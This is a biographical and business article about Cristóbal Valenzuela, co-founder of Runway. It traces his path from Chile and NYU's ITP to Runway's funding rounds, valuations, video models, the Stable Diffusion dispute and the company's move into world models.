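# Cristóbal Valenzuela: from Chile and NYU to the head of Runway

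## How did Valenzuela get from a business degree in Chile to an art and technology programme in New York?

Cristóbal Valenzuela (born 1989) is a Chilean technologist and artist who co-founded Runway, an artificial intelligence company in New York, and is now its co-chief executive. He studied business and design before working on AI. Runway began as his thesis at the Interactive Telecommunications Program (ITP), a graduate programme in art and technology at New York University's Tisch School of the Arts, where he studied from 2016 to 2018.

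### What Runway makes

Runway is best known for products that generate and edit video. On its home page, *Building Real-World Intelligence*, the company offers a browser-based suite for making video, images and audio, and a platform that lets programmers build the same models into their own software. It also sells a robotics toolkit that lets developers test robot control software in simulation before risking a real machine. Runway says its creative suite has more than 60 million users, but does not indicate how many of them pay.

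The video tools run on generative models, which are AI systems that learn patterns from many examples and produce new text, images or video. During training, a program adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the model until they capture which shapes, colours and textures tend to occur together, and which words tend to go with them. A user can then type a description and get a new picture. Valenzuela's example, in InvestChile's *AI video editing startup closes investment round in the US* (2022), was "dog with tie and hat", which the program draws pixel by pixel without consulting an image bank. A year earlier, in InvestChile's *Chileans bring AI closer to audiovisual production* (2021), he had said that filmmakers no longer needed to go out and record an actor with a camera. That claim went well beyond what the technology could do. In a podcast interview, Gradient Dissent's *Cristóbal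 Valenzuela — The Next Generation of Content Creation and AI*, he recalled that his demonstrations a few years before had produced blurry images about 100 pixels square, and that most people took them as a joke.

A world model is an AI system that represents an environment and predicts how it will change, including in response to actions. *Introducing General World Models* (Germanidis, 2023) gave Runway's version of the definition when the company began its research on them. An ordinary video generator takes a prompt and returns a finished clip. According to Runway's *Introducing GWM-1* (2025), the company's first family of world models, GWM-1, instead produces one frame at a time while the user watches, and the user can intervene with a camera movement, a robot command or a sound. Each new frame depends on the earlier frames and the latest action. If the user turns the camera left, the next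 frames have to show what is to the left, and if the user turns back, the first view should still be there.

The line between video generators and world models is not sharp. GWM-1 is built on one of Runway's video generators, and Germanidis had earlier described another, Gen-2, as a very early and limited world model, arguing that realistic motion requires some grasp of physics, though he conceded that Gen-2 struggled with complex camera and object movements. The idea also extends beyond landscapes and robots to computer interfaces. Solaris, a September 2026 system listed among Runway's *Research Papers*, generates a working interface frame by frame in response to the user's mouse, where a programmer would normally have to write code for every button.

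Very little of this was in Valenzuela's student project, which trained no models at all.

### Business, design and two lives in Santiago

Valenzuela grew up in Santiago and made home videos as a teenager. He later paid for his studies by building websites and producing promotional videos, according to NYU Tisch's biography of him, *Cristóbal Valenzuela*. He took a degree in economics and business management at Adolfo Ibáñez University, a private university in Chile, and then moved into design.

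The dates of Valenzuela's master's degree are less certain than most short biographies suggest. NYU Tisch describes him as "pursuing" a master's in arts and design in 2012, so he may have begun it that year or been partway through. Other biographies give 2012 as the year he obtained it. The only range of years comes from a weak source, Lessie AI's *cristobal valenzuela*, a machine-compiled profile that places him at Adolfo Ibáñez from 2008 to 2012 without naming a degree. He finished the master's in 2012 if those years cover both degrees, but probably started it then if they cover only the first. Adolfo Ibáñez does not appear to have published anything that would settle the dates. The safest reading is that he was studying design there in 2012.

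In *Cris Valenzuela, Founder/CEO RunwayML*, an episode of the technology podcast No Priors, Valenzuela said that he studied a combination of business and economics and then entered an unusual design programme. He did not give the years. He spent much of his time in the programme on physical computing, which is building objects that sense and respond to their surroundings, usually with cheap circuit boards such as the Arduino. The host, Sarah Guo, introduced him as someone with a degree in design, and he did not correct her, which is some evidence that he completed the master's.

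He was also consulting for banks. He told No Priors that for a while he thought of himself as having two lives, one in electronic art and one in finance, until a well-known Chilean photographer who was mentoring him disagreed. The photographer said that it was all the same world and that people had built the silos themselves, a view Valenzuela has repeated in various forms ever since.

After graduating, he taught design at Adolfo Ibáñez, first as a teaching and research assistant in the design school and later as an adjunct professor. NYU Tisch dates his first research into AI and art to this period, before he left Chile. He told Gradient Dissent that he had been working on something "completely unrelated" when he discovered the subject. Both accounts may be true, given the two lives he was leading.

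### What drew him to machine learning

Valenzuela became interested in two techniques that used image recognition in ways its inventors had hardly planned for. One was Deep Dream, which Alexander Mordvintsev created at Google to study what goes on inside a neural network (a model made of many layers of simple calculations). The program finds patterns in a picture that the network responds to, strengthens them, and repeats the process, so that a cloud's faint resemblance to an eye or a dog becomes vivid. In *Culture of Shipping, the Artist as CEO*, an interview with Felicis, one of Runway's investors, Valenzuela recalled that artists soon took up the program as a creative tool, and that this started him thinking about tools no one could have built before.

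The other was neural style transfer, which redraws one picture in the visual style of another. In Lengyel's 2020 interview, *We shape our tools and thereafter our tools shape us*, Valenzuela recalls coming across the artist Gene Kogan's style transfer work while he had a job in Chile, and not knowing how Kogan had made it. He read about neural networks until he became obsessed with them, then quit his job and left the country. He also remembers the artist Kyle McDonald walking around with a laptop whose camera fed a recognition model that described in words whatever was in front of it.

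Valenzuela has given different dates for this discovery. He told Felicis it was around 2015, said 2015 or 2016 on No Priors, and told Gradient Dissent it was 2016 or 2017. The last estimate is too late, because he made the discovery before he arrived at ITP in 2016. The arrival date follows from a 2018 essay on Runway's website, written within months of finishing the programme, in which he said he had enrolled nearly two years earlier.

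### ITP

A scholarship paid for the move. ITP is a two-year master's programme inside an arts school, where students write software and build electronics whether or not they trained as engineers. Valenzuela described it to Felicis as an art school for engineers and an engineering school for artists, where a deep learning researcher might sit beside a conceptual performance artist. NYU Entrepreneurship's *Inside the Leslie Founders Roundtable with Cristóbal Valenzuela, Founder of Runway* emphasizes the freedom to explore. It is fairly clear why the programme would attract someone who wanted to make things with neural networks but had no computer science degree. He wrote in the 2018 essay that he went there to build "creative, bizarre, and unexpected projects" with machine learning.

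The first project, made in a class with Daniel Shiffman, a teacher of programming for artists, was an app that told a story from a set of pictures. It used a neural network that other researchers had trained to write captions. For a class with Sam Lavigne, Valenzuela used the same network in a video tool. A user supplied one clip, and the tool found a scene with a similar meaning in another. He was struck by how much he could do with a single model.

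In December 2017 Valenzuela and Germanidis, a fellow student, released Uncanny Road, a drawing tool that turned users' sketches into an endless synthetic street. It used generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images, a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. They based the tool on two research papers published that year.

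Shiffman was also behind ml5.js, a library for running machine learning in a web browser. It is built on TensorFlow.js, a more technical library, and replaces much of the difficult code with short commands in JavaScript, the language of web pages. A beginner can therefore open a page and try a model without installing anything. The idea came from Shiffman and a group of ITP students, including Valenzuela. They drew inspiration from p5.js, a JavaScript library for artists, and from the Processing Foundation, which promotes software literacy in the visual arts. In 2018 Valenzuela described himself as "assisting" under Shiffman's guidance, although some accounts make ml5.js sound like Valenzuela's invention.

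### The thesis

Valenzuela needed a short name for his thesis project when he talked to his advisers. He wanted to build a platform for models, and he told Lengyel that such a platform was already called a runway.

In *Runway*, the thesis description on ITP's website, Valenzuela argued that commercial uses of machine learning were everywhere, but experiments with it remained largely confined to computer scientists and engineers. He compared it to computer vision, which had spread among artists in the early 2000s once tools such as OpenCV, a free library of image-processing code, made it easier to use. He expected machine learning to reach further because it could handle text and sound as well as pictures.

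The 2018 essay makes the same case through the history of painting. Before 1841 a painter had to grind pigment, mix it with linseed oil and keep it in a pig's bladder, which made working outdoors inconvenient. Then John Goffe Rand invented the collapsible metal paint tube, and the Impressionists could carry their colours into a field. Valenzuela argued that trained models were still as awkward to use as paint before the tube. Researchers gave many of them away, but to run one, an artist might have to compile obscure code and work through instructions written for engineers. The analogy is good on convenience but weaker on control, because a painter with a tube can still mix any colour, while a user of someone else's trained model is limited to what its makers taught it.

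Valenzuela deliberately accepted that limit. He proposed a desktop application for macOS, Windows and Linux that would leave out data collection, network design and training, and offer only finished models with dependable outputs. His list included image recognition, pose estimation, image segmentation (dividing a picture into its separate objects), and text and sound generation. Most of these analyse existing material. The user would choose a model from a library, give it an input, and send the output to another program.

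A dancer who wants to make music by moving can open Runway, pick a model that detects body positions, and select her webcam as the input. For every frame of video, the model returns the horizontal and vertical positions of key points such as the wrists, elbows and knees. Runway passes these to a music program such as Max/MSP, where a simple rule can make the pitch rise as she raises her arm. If the picture is 480 pixels high and her right wrist is 120 pixels from the top, the wrist is three quarters of the way up. If she has spread two octaves, or 24 semitones, over the full height, the program plays the note 18 semitones above the lowest. The same positions could move a figure in Unity, a program for building 3D games, or steer a drawing in Processing, a programming environment for artists. Valenzuela had tried something similar in March 2018, when he used pose detection to turn a live view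 of a pavement into sound for a class in interactive music.

The application relied on Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run, so models with incompatible requirements can share a computer. Valenzuela's layer on top of Docker started the chosen model and passed data between it and other programs over a network connection.

A few weeks before his thesis defence, Valenzuela put out an open call for testers and chose about 200. Within a couple of weeks, he wrote, people had connected gaze and pose detection to Unity and tried object recognition in other creative software. Teachers also liked the tool because they could explain how a model worked without spending the lesson on installation problems. Because the testers were volunteers and the account is his own, it is better evidence that the tool worked than that artists in general wanted it. Early users still had to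 install CUDA, the software that lets programs use Nvidia's graphics chips. Valenzuela was franker about the tool's shortcomings later, telling Gradient Dissent that the first versions weren't enough for most creative people.

### After the degree

Valenzuela finished at ITP in 2018 and stayed at NYU as a researcher. Lessie AI dates the job from June 2018 to February 2019, but NYU Tisch's *ITP Alum Interviewed in Getting Simple*, a notice from July 2019, still described him as a researcher at ITP. The university is the better source, though such biographies often go out of date. By the time of Lengyel's interview he was a former researcher. He also held a fellowship in 2018 at Paperspace, a company that rents out computing power for machine learning, and before the 2019 notice he had co-founded Latent Studio, a small creative studio specialising in AI.

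Some later biographies mistakenly name the Santiago Museum of Contemporary Art, the Lollapalooza music festival, Stanford University and several others as Valenzuela's sponsors. In the same notice, NYU Tisch named two sponsors, Google and the Processing Foundation, and listed the others as places that had exhibited his projects. UPF's *Valenzuela, Cristóbal*, a speaker's biography from a university in Barcelona, also lists them as exhibitors. One of the exhibitions, the 2017 New Latin Wave festival in New York, has a record from the time. Its curator's notes, GitHub's *new latin wave*, include Valenzuela among eight Latin American artists from ITP whose work was on show. Someone probably merged the two halves of a sentence about sponsors and exhibitors, and others copied the mistake.

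## How did Runway become a company, and who has paid for it?

By the end of 2018, Valenzuela's thesis had become a company with three founders and $2 million from investors. Runway has now raised about $860 million in total, nearly three quarters of it in two rounds since April 2025.

### The founders

Valenzuela's co-founders, Anastasis Germanidis and Alejandro Matamala, were also ITP graduates. Matamala is Chilean and Germanidis Greek, according to InvestChile. Germanidis had already built Uncanny Road with Valenzuela. Felicis' *Runway AI* lists Germanidis as chief technology officer and Matamala as chief design officer. All three founders made art as well as software. Amplify Partners, an early investor, wrote in *Our Series A Investment in Runway* that they had exhibited at contemporary art centres and festivals around the world, and that this helped them understand what their users wanted.

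VentureBeat's *RunwayML raises $8.5 million for its AI-powered media creation tools* also lists unnamed researchers from Disney Research, IBM Research, Stanford and elsewhere among the founders. Runway names only three founders, so these institutions are probably where early members of the team had worked.

In 2018 Valenzuela, Germanidis and Matamala gave a talk at a workshop on machine learning for creativity and design at NeurIPS, one of the main academic conferences on machine learning. The title, "Runway: Adding artificial intelligence capabilities to design and creative platforms", suggests that they still meant to supply models to the programs designers already used, as in the thesis, rather than replace them.

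### A catalogue of models

Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, describes Runway's first product as an "app store" of machine learning models. In July 2019 The Verge profiled Valenzuela and gave two examples of what the product could do, which NYU Tisch's *ITP Alum Profiled in The Verge* (2019) reproduces. An animator could use pose detection instead of expensive motion capture equipment. An editor who found a stray coffee cup in a fantasy drama could use a segmentation model to pick out the cup instead of painting over it by hand.

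The company soon added model training, which the thesis had deliberately left out. By late 2020, users could train their own models in a web browser and connect them to other software. In a press release that December, Runway counted more than 50,000 user-trained models and more than 900,000 model runs. Those figures measure usage but not how many people were paying. New Balance's designers used the product to work on sneakers, the band YACHT used it for an album, and teachers at NYU, MIT and the Rhode Island School of Design used it in their courses.

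### Fifty rejections and a quick yes

Valenzuela remembers the early fundraising as hard. "There's always doubt when you get 50 rejections," he told Konrad (2026), in *Runway's Cris Valenzuela*. He collected the rejection emails from well-known venture capital firms and shared them with the whole staff as motivation. Fifty is a round number recalled years later, and it may cover more than one attempt to raise money.

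According to Amplify, one of its investors had coffee in September 2018 with Philipp Schmitt, a designer who used neural networks to generate ideas for chairs. Schmitt complained that tools meant for researchers were hard to work with. A few weeks later he introduced the investor to Valenzuela, who showed her around ITP, and Amplify invested soon afterwards. That timing matches the $2 million seed round of December 2018, which VentureBeat reported two years later as previously undisclosed. In its December 2020 press release, Runway gave its total funding as $10.5 million after a Series A of $8.5 million, which supports the seed round figure.

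### The rounds

A funding round is a sale of new shares to investors. The first is usually called the seed round, and later ones take letters in order. The lead investor normally negotiates the price, and the others buy on the same terms. Runway has announced these rounds:

| Round | Date | Amount | Lead investor | Other notable investors | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | December 2018 | $2 million | Not disclosed | Amplify Partners | Not disclosed |
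| Series A | December 16, 2020 | $8.5 million | Amplify Partners | Lux Capital, Compound | Not disclosed |
| Series B | December 15, 2021 | $35 million | Coatue | Amplify Partners, Lux Capital, Compound | Not disclosed |
| Series C | December 5, 2022 | $50 million | Felicis | Coatue, Amplify Partners, Lux Capital, Compound, Madrona | $500 million |
| Series C extension | June 29, 2023 | $141 million | None named | Google, Nvidia, Salesforce Ventures | $1.5 billion |
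| Series D | April 3, 2025 | $308 million | General Atlantic | Fidelity, Baillie Gifford, Nvidia, SoftBank | $3 billion or $3.3 billion |
| Series E | February 10, 2026 | $315 million | General Atlantic | Nvidia, AMD Ventures, Adobe Ventures, Fidelity, AllianceBernstein, Mirae Asset, Felicis | $5.3 billion |

Sacra's profile covers events as late as November 2026 and lists no round after Series E.

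The amounts Runway raised are more certain than its valuations. Felicis, which led Series C, gives the $500 million valuation itself, but the later valuations mostly come from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. Reuters' *AI company Runway valued at $1.5 billion in latest funding* (2023) and Bloomberg's *AI Video Startup Runway Valued at $5.3 Billion With New Funding* (2026) each rely on one unnamed source. Verdict noted at the time that Runway did not disclose a valuation for Series D either.

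The rounds add up to $859.5 million, which agrees with the $860 million in CryptoRank's *Gen AI Video Startup Runway Raises $315M Led By General Atlantic*, a reposted news story. Sacra gives about $1.05 billion, roughly $191 million more. Series C and its extension together come to exactly $191 million, so Sacra may have counted them twice. Earlier published totals are also consistent with the lower figure. Advisor Perspectives (2023), republishing a Bloomberg story, reported about $237 million after the extension, when the rounds came to $236.5 million. Garfinkle (2025), in *Runway's AI transformed films*, reported more than $500 million in July 2025, when the rounds came to $544.5 million.

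### What the valuations mean

A valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. It does not mean that anyone has offered to buy the whole company for that amount. The pre-money valuation is the value investors agree on before they pay, and the post-money valuation adds their payment to it. Sacra describes Runway's $5.3 billion as post-money. The company was therefore worth $4.985 billion before Series E, and the new investors' share was:

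$315 million ÷ $5,300 million = 5.9%

If $5.3 billion had been Runway's valuation before the round, its valuation afterward would have been $5.615 billion, and the same investment would have bought 5.6% of the company.

The same distinction probably explains why Series D has two valuations. Before Series E, The Information reported that Runway was discussing a pre-money valuation of at least $5 billion, 67% higher than in Series D. Dividing $5 billion by 1.67 gives about $3 billion. Adding the $308 million raised in Series D gives $3.3 billion, so $3 billion is likely the pre-money valuation and $3.3 billion the post-money one.

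Each existing Runway share gained about 50% in the ten months between Series D and Series E, ignoring any shares that Runway issued to staff in between. That figure compares the company's value just after Series D, $3.3 billion, with its value just before Series E, $4.985 billion. Comparing $3 billion with $5.3 billion gives a rise of 77%, but part of that is cash that investors put in.

Each round also reduces earlier shareholders' portion of the company. If all the valuations since December 2022 are post-money, Runway sold 10% in Series C, 9.4% in the extension, 9.3% in Series D and 5.9% in Series E. Shareholders from before Series C would still own about 70%, again ignoring staff shares. None of the funding announcements includes Valenzuela's stake.

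In each of its last two rounds, Runway raised less than it had reportedly sought. Palazzolo reported in *Runway, an AI Video Startup, in Talks With General Atlantic* that the company was discussing raising $450 million at a valuation of about $4 billion. Runway then raised about a third less in its Series D, at a lower valuation. Before the Series E, The Information reported a target of around $500 million. Runway raised only $315 million, though at almost exactly the valuation it had been discussing. Reports of talks describe what a company hopes for, and Runway may also have chosen to sell fewer shares.

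### What the money was for

Runway spent most of its early money on staff. In *Runway raises $8.5M Series A*, Valenzuela (2020) thanked his investors and former teachers, then added a "translation: we are hiring!" According to the press release for the same round, the company would hire in research and engineering.

A year later the company had settled on video. In *Runway raises $35M Series B*, Valenzuela (2021) wrote that the company would use the new funds to bring automation to video editing, and he welcomed two partners from Coatue for their experience in selling software.

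By the time of Runway's Series C, text-to-image programs had made generative models famous, and Runway had helped create one of the best known, Stable Diffusion. Valenzuela now wanted money for models as well as tools. In *Runway raises $50M Series C*, Valenzuela (2022) discussed multimodal systems, which handle several kinds of media, such as text, images and video. He also discussed hiring for research, sales and an in-house creative agency. Several people who built software for programmers invested their own money, including Soumith Chintala, a creator of the machine learning library PyTorch, and Lukas Biewald, chief executive of Weights & Biases, which produces the Gradient Dissent podcast.

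The extension came less than seven months later, at three times the valuation. In between, Runway released its first two video generators, Gen-1 and Gen-2. In *Runway raises $141 million to continue building the future of creativity*, Valenzuela (2023) listed in-house research first among the uses for the money. He told Bloomberg that the research would focus on keeping objects consistent from one frame to the next and giving users more control.

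Runway planned to use part of its Series D to make films, which is unusual for a software company. In its announcement, reposted by General Atlantic as *Runway Series D Funding* (2025), Runway said it would expand Runway Studios, its film and animation studio, and continue its research into generating media. SiliconANGLE's *AI video generation startup Runway raises $308M round at $3B valuation* (2025) reported that Runway was advertising for a screenwriter, a visual effects artist, an animator and a director to arrange data partnerships. The article speculated that an in-house creative team might also produce training data.

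Valenzuela (2026) wrote in *New Funding to Scale World Simulation* that Runway would use the Series E money mainly to pre-train the next generation of world models and take them into new products and industries. Pre-training is the first long stage of training, in which a model learns general patterns from a very large dataset. For today's leading models, it requires thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, so a large part of the money is likely to go on computing.

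### Why chip makers and Adobe bought shares

Nvidia makes the chips on which Runway trains and runs its models, and it has joined three rounds in a row. Neither company has given its reasons in the funding announcements. The press release for the 2023 extension comes closest, quoting Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as he praises Runway's work with Nvidia computing "in the cloud" (Runway, 2023). Money that Nvidia invests in a company like Runway can return to it as chip sales, and a successful video model also shows other customers what the chips can do. Since the 2023 extension, Runway has contracted with CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing, for new Nvidia systems, and it moved one of its video models to a still newer Nvidia design in a day, according to Sacra.

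AMD, Nvidia's competitor, has a similar reason to want video companies to use its hardware. SiliconANGLE's *World model startup Runway closes $315M funding round* (2026) reported that both chip makers had backed World Labs, a rival developer of world models, as well as Runway. AMD agreed in September 2026 to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion, according to Sacra.

Adobe had more to lose from Runway, because it sells Premiere and After Effects, which professionals use for much of the editing and effects work that Runway wants to automate. But under a multi-year partnership, Adobe gets exclusive early access to new Runway models and can offer them in its own products, starting with Gen-4.5 in Firefly. In return, Runway reaches Adobe's customers. Adobe also owns some Runway shares, so it would gain something if Runway's success took business from it. Google is in a similar position. It invested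 in Runway in 2023 and competes with it through its own video model, Veo, which Runway also offers to its users.

### Revenue against valuation

Runway sells subscriptions to individuals, larger contracts to companies, and access to its models for use in other firms' software. Most public figures for its income are annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of current subscriptions and contracts. A customer who buys a $76 monthly plan adds $912 to ARR at once, although Runway has received only $76. ARR can therefore be much higher than the revenue a fast-growing company has earned over the past year, and it falls just as quickly if customers leave.

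The early ARR figures are Sacra's estimates and don't quite agree. Sacra's *Runway vs. OpenAI* gives $25 million at the end of 2023 and $84 million in 2024. Sacra's main profile gives $96 million at the end of 2025, up 37% for the year, which implies $70 million for 2024. Growth from $84 million would be only 14%. Sacra's 2025 figure is also far below the $300 million in annualised revenue that Runway had reportedly aimed to reach by the end of that year.

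Growth picked up sharply in the spring of 2026. Sacra estimates that ARR reached $100 million in April. On May 8, Germanidis wrote that Runway had added more than $40 million in the second quarter, which was less than half over. He called it the biggest period of growth in the company's history, according to *Runway ARR 突破 2 亿美元*, an article on the Chinese technology news site TMTPost. Sacra estimates that ARR reached $200 million in August, and Runway disclosed that figure on September 8.

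Much of this came from existing customers spending more. In August Runway reported net revenue retention above 300%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were together paying more than three times as much, even counting those who had left. One very large company had increased its usage 17-fold. That is a good sign for the product, but it could leave Runway dependent on a few big accounts. The company has not said how its ARR divides between business contracts and individual subscriptions.

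On November 3, 2026, Germanidis forecast that ARR would reach $450 million by the end of the year. Starting from $200 million in August, Runway would have to add $250 million in four or five months, or between $1.6 million and $2 million a day. It had added about $100 million in the previous four months, and a little over $1 million a day early in the second quarter. Runway may reach that target, since it had just doubled in size and Germanidis could see the autumn's sales when he made the forecast.

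Sacra calculated that the $5.3 billion valuation was about 53 times ARR when Series E closed. By August, revenue had doubled and Runway had not raised a new round, so the same valuation was 26.5 times ARR. Investors were paying for future growth, including from world models, which Runway had launched as a product only two months before the round closed.

Investors at first valued Higgsfield, a rival AI video company founded in 2025, much more cautiously than Runway. In January 2026 it was valued at $1.3 billion, about 6.5 times its annualized sales of $200 million a few weeks earlier. *AI video startup Higgsfield eyes a $5bn valuation* (Constantin, 2026) reported that annualized sales had reached $500 million by the summer. In August its valuation rose to $5.4 billion. Well under two years after its founding, Higgsfield was worth slightly more than Runway and had far higher sales.

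The two sales figures are not strictly comparable. Higgsfield's is a revenue run rate, which scales recent sales up to a full year and may include purchases that customers won't repeat. Sacra also classes Higgsfield as a production platform rather than a model developer. A platform that relies on other companies' models has to pay for them, so it may keep less of each dollar than a company selling its own. That could justify a higher multiple for Runway, but Runway has to pay to train its models. The August valuation was about 11 times Higgsfield's annualised sales. Runway's multiple would fall to about 12 times ARR if its ARR reached $450 million and its valuation didn't change.

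## What has he done with the company as its chief executive?

Valenzuela has changed Runway's product three times. The company began with a catalogue of other people's models, then made a video editor, and then trained its own video models. It now builds world models and software for robots.

### From a catalogue to an editor

By 2021 Runway was selling a video editor that ran in a web browser. Matamala told InvestChile that the company was "reinventing tools such as Adobe Photoshop or Premiere". The product's appeal was lower production time and cost. People who edit video spend much of their day on jobs like rotoscoping, which means cutting a moving figure out of its background. An artist working by hand may have to trace or correct the outline on every frame, which is 240 frames for a ten-second shot at 24 frames a second. A segmentation model finds the outline, so the artist only has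 to fix its mistakes. Valenzuela's thesis had offered the same kind of model, but users had to connect it to other software themselves.

### Stable Diffusion and the quarrel over it

Runway also did research. Latent diffusion, the technique behind Stable Diffusion, comes from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, which Robin Rombach, Andreas Blattmann, Dominik Lorenz, Patrick Esser and Björn Ommer released in December 2021. Esser worked at Runway, and the others belonged to Ommer's research group, which had moved from Heidelberg to LMU Munich.

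To train a diffusion model, a program adds random noise to pictures, and the model learns to predict that noise so it can be subtracted. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, with a text prompt guiding each step. Doing this for every pixel is slow, so latent diffusion works on a compressed version of the picture. In Stable Diffusion, a picture 512 pixels square, with three colour values per pixel, holds 786,432 numbers. The compressed version is a 64 by 64 grid with four values at each point, or 16,384 numbers, 48 times fewer. A decoder then turns the result back into a full-size picture. This reduction is why people could run Stable Diffusion on a home graphics card.

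Stability AI, a London company, provided the computing power to train Stable Diffusion and led its release in August 2022. That October, Runway published version 1.5 on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Stability AI, which had been holding that version back, asked Hugging Face to take it down as leaked intellectual property. Valenzuela replied on the site that Esser at Runway and Rombach at LMU Munich had developed Stable Diffusion, and that Runway had not violated anyone's rights. He also thanked Stability AI for donating the computing power. Stability AI withdrew its request.

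Valenzuela had good grounds for claiming the right to publish the model, because it carried an open licence. Credit for the invention is shared more widely, since Runway employed only one of the paper's five authors. In August 2024 Runway removed its models, including version 1.5, from Hugging Face without explanation.

### Its own video models

In February 2023, Runway announced Gen-1, a model that restyled existing footage to match a written description or a picture. Gen-2 followed in March and could make a clip from text alone. By training its own models, Runway stopped depending on those that other researchers released for free.

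OpenAI announced its video generator, Sora, in February 2024, when Runway had about 85 employees and OpenAI had more than 700. "Sometimes a sling and a stone is all you need," Valenzuela told Robison (2024), in *As OpenAI targets Hollywood with Sora*. He also admitted it was time to go faster. Kamil Sindi, now Runway's chief technology officer, told Merlin, in *Is Runway the one to bring an artist's soul to AI?*, that the company's existential crisis lasted 20 minutes because nobody had time to panic. Runway released Gen-3 Alpha in June, almost six months before OpenAI opened Sora to the public.

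In March 2025, Runway released Gen-4, which could keep a character or object looking the same from shot to shot. Any story with more than one shot needs this, and the earlier models did it badly. Runway released Gen-4.5 that December and soon announced sound for it, along with a way to apply one change to every shot of a video.

In October 2026 Runway still called Gen-4.5 the world's best video model on its home page, a claim that is hard to reconcile with what it was selling. Over the summer it had advertised unlimited use of Seedance 2.5, a video model from the Chinese company ByteDance, to subscribers on its new Max plans. Its platform for programmers also sells access to other labs' models. Valenzuela has partly returned to what he started with, a catalogue of other developers' models, though it now includes Runway's own.

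### Film and television

Biographies of Valenzuela often cite *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, which won seven Academy Awards in 2023, without specifying Runway's contribution. Evan Halleck, a visual effects artist on the film, used a Runway tool to clean up footage the crew had already shot for the scene in which two rocks have a conversation. According to Robison, the tool took minutes to remove pulleys and other film gear from green-screen shots, which would have taken Halleck half a day. The film reached cinemas in March 2022, almost a year before Gen-1, and none of its Oscars was for visual effects.

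Valenzuela says he is pursuing film because better tools would let the unheard "99% of the world" make movies. He calls the result Hollywood 2.0. When jobs come up, he points to the orchestras that once accompanied silent films, which disappeared and were followed by sound engineers and effects artists. His best-known deals, however, have been with companies that already make films.

In September 2024 Lionsgate, the studio behind *The Hunger Games* and *John Wick*, agreed to let Runway train a custom model on its film and television library. Its filmmakers would use the model to plan scenes and finish footage. Michael Burns, Lionsgate's vice chair, said at Runway's 2025 festival that everyone who didn't talk about using such tools was using them, Garfinkle reported. But TheWrap reported in September 2025 that the Lionsgate project had run into trouble, partly because even a studio's whole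 library was too small to train a capable model.

AMC Networks signed up with Runway in June 2025 for the more modest purpose of making marketing images and sketching out shows before filming them. Trend Hunter's *Runway Launches Its First World Model* (2026), an article written with AI assistance, still listed both companies as partners in May 2026. A Washington Post profile excerpted in NYU Tisch's *ITP Alum Cristóbal Valenzuela, CEO of Runway, Featured in Post Next 50* credits Runway with deals with most of the major film studios, but the excerpt does not name them. Studio staff may also use Runway's tools without a deal.

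Runway has done more for independent filmmakers through its AI Film Festival. The first, in 2023, drew 300 submissions and played in small New York theatres. The 2025 festival drew 6,000 and sold out a show at Lincoln Center, with the directors Harmony Korine and Gaspar Noé among the judges. The winner, Jacob Adler's *Total Pixel Space*, is a short film about how many images could exist. Adler worked on it for more than a year and generated tens of thousands of images. He told Garfinkle that AI suits surreal images and philosophical ideas, and that complex human interactions are better filmed with a camera.

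Under Valenzuela, Runway also launched the Hundred Film Fund in September 2024, with $5 million for up to 100 projects that used AI. It offered grants from $5,000 to more than $1 million. Split evenly among 100 films, the initial sum would come to $50,000 each, enough for a short or part of a feature.

### Meta's approach

Bloomberg reported in June 2025 that Meta had discussed buying Runway but that the talks had gone no further. Garfinkle wrote in July that Meta had "reportedly approached" the company before investing billions in Scale AI, which prepares training data. Later accounts were firmer, and Masters of Scale's *Runway CEO*, the page for a 2025 podcast interview with Valenzuela, credits him with rejecting Meta's "reported acquisition offer". Because the original report described talks and neither company has published terms, it is safer to say that he turned down an approach.

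The podcast's producers advertised the interview as revealing why he had rebuffed Meta. Around the time of the talks, he told The Verge that Runway had more interesting intellectual challenges as an independent company, at least for now. Runway's valuation rose in its next funding round, so its shareholders did not lose money on paper by waiting.

### Simulating the world

By then Valenzuela was steering Runway towards a larger goal than film. Germanidis had announced the company's research on general world models in December 2023, acknowledging that such a model would still need consistent maps of its surroundings, a way for users to move around in them, and the ability to model how people behave.

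Valenzuela told Garfinkle in 2025 that AI labs had been "very obsessed with simulating the human mind", which might be the wrong approach in the long term. He wanted to simulate how the world works. When Runway launched GWM-1 that December, it argued that progress in robotics, disease and scientific discovery needs systems that try things and learn from their mistakes, which is quicker and cheaper in a simulation. Germanidis explained at the launch why video had come first. *Runway releases its first world model* quotes him as saying that a model trained to predict pixels, with enough scale and the right data, would come to understand how the world works.

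The weak point is the step from predicting pixels to understanding. A model can produce a convincing splash without getting the forces right, and a robot that relies on it will make mistakes. Valenzuela also overstates the contrast between Runway and the rest of the industry. The subheading of *Runway started by helping filmmakers* (Bellan, 2026) describes every major lab as betting on language and Runway as betting they are wrong, but The Decoder's *Runway unveils first general world model alongside major Gen-4.5 upgrades* describes several labs, including Google, racing to build world models. Runway also relies on language models itself. Users steer its latest world model with written instructions, and a language model can write the description of the world for them.

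GWM-1 was a set of three models that Runway hoped to merge later. GWM Worlds produced places to explore, GWM Avatars produced talking characters, and GWM Robotics predicted what a robot's camera would see after a given movement. Runway has since turned the avatars into a product called Characters. Runway says it takes about 37 milliseconds to make each frame, which is fast enough for video at 24 frames a second, where each frame can take just under 42. The character still takes 1.75 seconds to start answering after the user stops speaking, which is a long pause in conversation.

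Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026) followed on September 3. The user first describes what stays the same, such as the setting, the characters and the laws of physics, and then sends timed instructions for what changes, such as a character drawing a sword or a room flooding. The model generates each new frame from the fixed description, a first picture, the user's latest instructions and a limited number of recent frames. If the user passes a house that was not in the description or the first picture, and returns after the frames showing it have dropped out, the model has to generate the house again from scratch. Runway concedes that long-term memory is imperfect and that fast camera turns degrade the picture.

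Runway also wants other AI systems to train inside these worlds. In one test, its researchers put a humanoid robot between a red flag and a blue flag and told an AI agent to steer it to one or the other. The agent succeeded on its first try each time, and then steered the robot to the red flag followed by the blue one. The result is encouraging, but the agent had only four movements to choose from and two objects to find.

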